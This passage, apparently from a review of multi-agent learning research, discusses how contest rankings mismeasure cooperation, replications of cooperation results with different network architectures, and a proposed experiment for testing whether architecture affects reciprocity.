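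The contest ranked teams by their own agents' earnings, which is a poor measure of cooperation. High-scoring teams often left the other agents badly off, especially teams that used hand-written rules. In one recorded game, two agents from the same team killed the only outsider and then shared the territory.

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, tried to separate social abilities from general competence in the contest results. They used labels for which of seven demands, such as reciprocity or following a convention, each scenario made. Their model predicts an entry's score by multiplying seven numbers, one for each demand. If the scenario makes that demand, the number is the entry's ability to meet it. Otherwise, it is a base rate that reflects the entry's general competence. An entry with a base rate of 0.95 would score about 0.70 in a scenario with no demands.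 If its ability to reciprocate were 0.5, it would score about 0.37 in a scenario that demanded only reciprocity.

The higher-scoring entries had higher base rates, so they did well in scenarios that made no social demands. Some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and at following conventions. This is good evidence that the ranking did not order entries by how well they cooperated. It is weaker evidence about their abilities, which Tešić and colleagues inferred from scores without observing whether an entry reciprocated. Some demands always appeared in the same scenarios, so their effects could not be separated. The model also did not account for which game an entry was playing, so an entry that was bad at one game could appear to lack the social abilities that game was labelled as requiring.

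A successor contest replaced the learning agents with language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 25 teams, whose agents haggled over prices, organised strikes and negotiated alliances in text. Every team had to use the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and could change only the program around it, which handled tasks such as memory and calculation. Only five entries did significantly better than a baseline agent designed to act rationally. The entries differed in how well they cooperated although the network never changed, so these differences must come from the programs or from chance. Smith and colleagues blame many failures on the language model's limitations, which is plausible, but they would need to test a second model to show it.

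### Repeating known results with new networks

Researchers can also test for an effect of architecture by repeating a well-known result with a different network. Son and colleagues partly did this for a 2020 finding by Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi that letting agents choose their partners helps cooperation to emerge. In the 2020 version, the network that chose partners could implicitly distinguish between agents. Son and colleagues replaced it with a small network that scores each candidate separately and can identify a candidate only if its input includes the code.

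Cooperation still emerged in five of the six settings. With five or ten past moves visible, it usually followed the same stages as in the original: a rise, a wave of exploitation, a period of mutual defection and a recovery. With one move and no identity code, cooperation spread quickly without these stages, and with one move and the code, it mostly failed. The main result therefore held with the new network, but only when the network had suitable information. Replacing the network also changed the information it received about the candidates, so the test did not isolate the effect of architecture.

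A replication that uses a new network should also rerun the old one. If Lee and colleagues had changed the network when they tried to reproduce LOQA's cooperation, they might have blamed the new network for the failed runs.

### A design for testing reciprocity

Reciprocity would be a good trait to test because it is simple to measure as *a* − *b*, where *a* is an agent's cooperation rate after its partner cooperates and *b* is its rate after its partner defects. Experimenters could train a feedforward network, a GRU and a transformer on each of three games (the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Coins and Clean Up), using both a policy-gradient method and deep Q-learning. They would train every combination twice, once with partners of the same architecture and once with a common set of frozen partners. With 40 seeds for each of the 36 conditions, the experiment would take 1,440 runs.

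All agents would see the same window of past observations, and the experimenters would reset the GRU's state at the start of each window so that it held no information from earlier observations. They would match the number of weights across architectures, repeat some conditions with networks twice as large, and give each architecture the same number of tuning attempts. They would train the agents until their behaviour stopped changing.

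The computing time is no longer prohibitive. Ye and colleagues' world runs 100 million training steps in under an hour on one graphics processor, so 1,440 runs of that length would take at most 60 days on one processor, or two days on thirty. *SocialJax* (2025) provides nine social-dilemma games that run quickly on graphics processors, with a standard way to evaluate agents.

After training, the experimenters would freeze every agent and pair it with partners it had not trained with. These would include agents from other runs and architectures, and a scripted player that switches between cooperation and defection at unpredictable times so that both *a* and *b* can be measured. In separate tests, they would measure each agent's skill by rewarding it directly for collecting coins or cleaning the river. They would also train each network to imitate a scripted reciprocator, to check that it can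 represent that behaviour.

Suppose the average values of *a* − *b* came out like this:

| | Policy gradient | Deep Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Transformer | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The GRU's average reciprocity score over the learning rules is 0.55 and the transformer's is 0.35, but the whole difference comes from the policy-gradient runs, so it is due to the combination of transformer and learning rule. If GRU agents instead reciprocated more under both rules, in all three games and against the common partners, the experimenters could reasonably credit the architecture. If the skill tests then showed that the difference disappeared among equally skilled agents, the GRU probably made agents more reciprocal by making them more competent.
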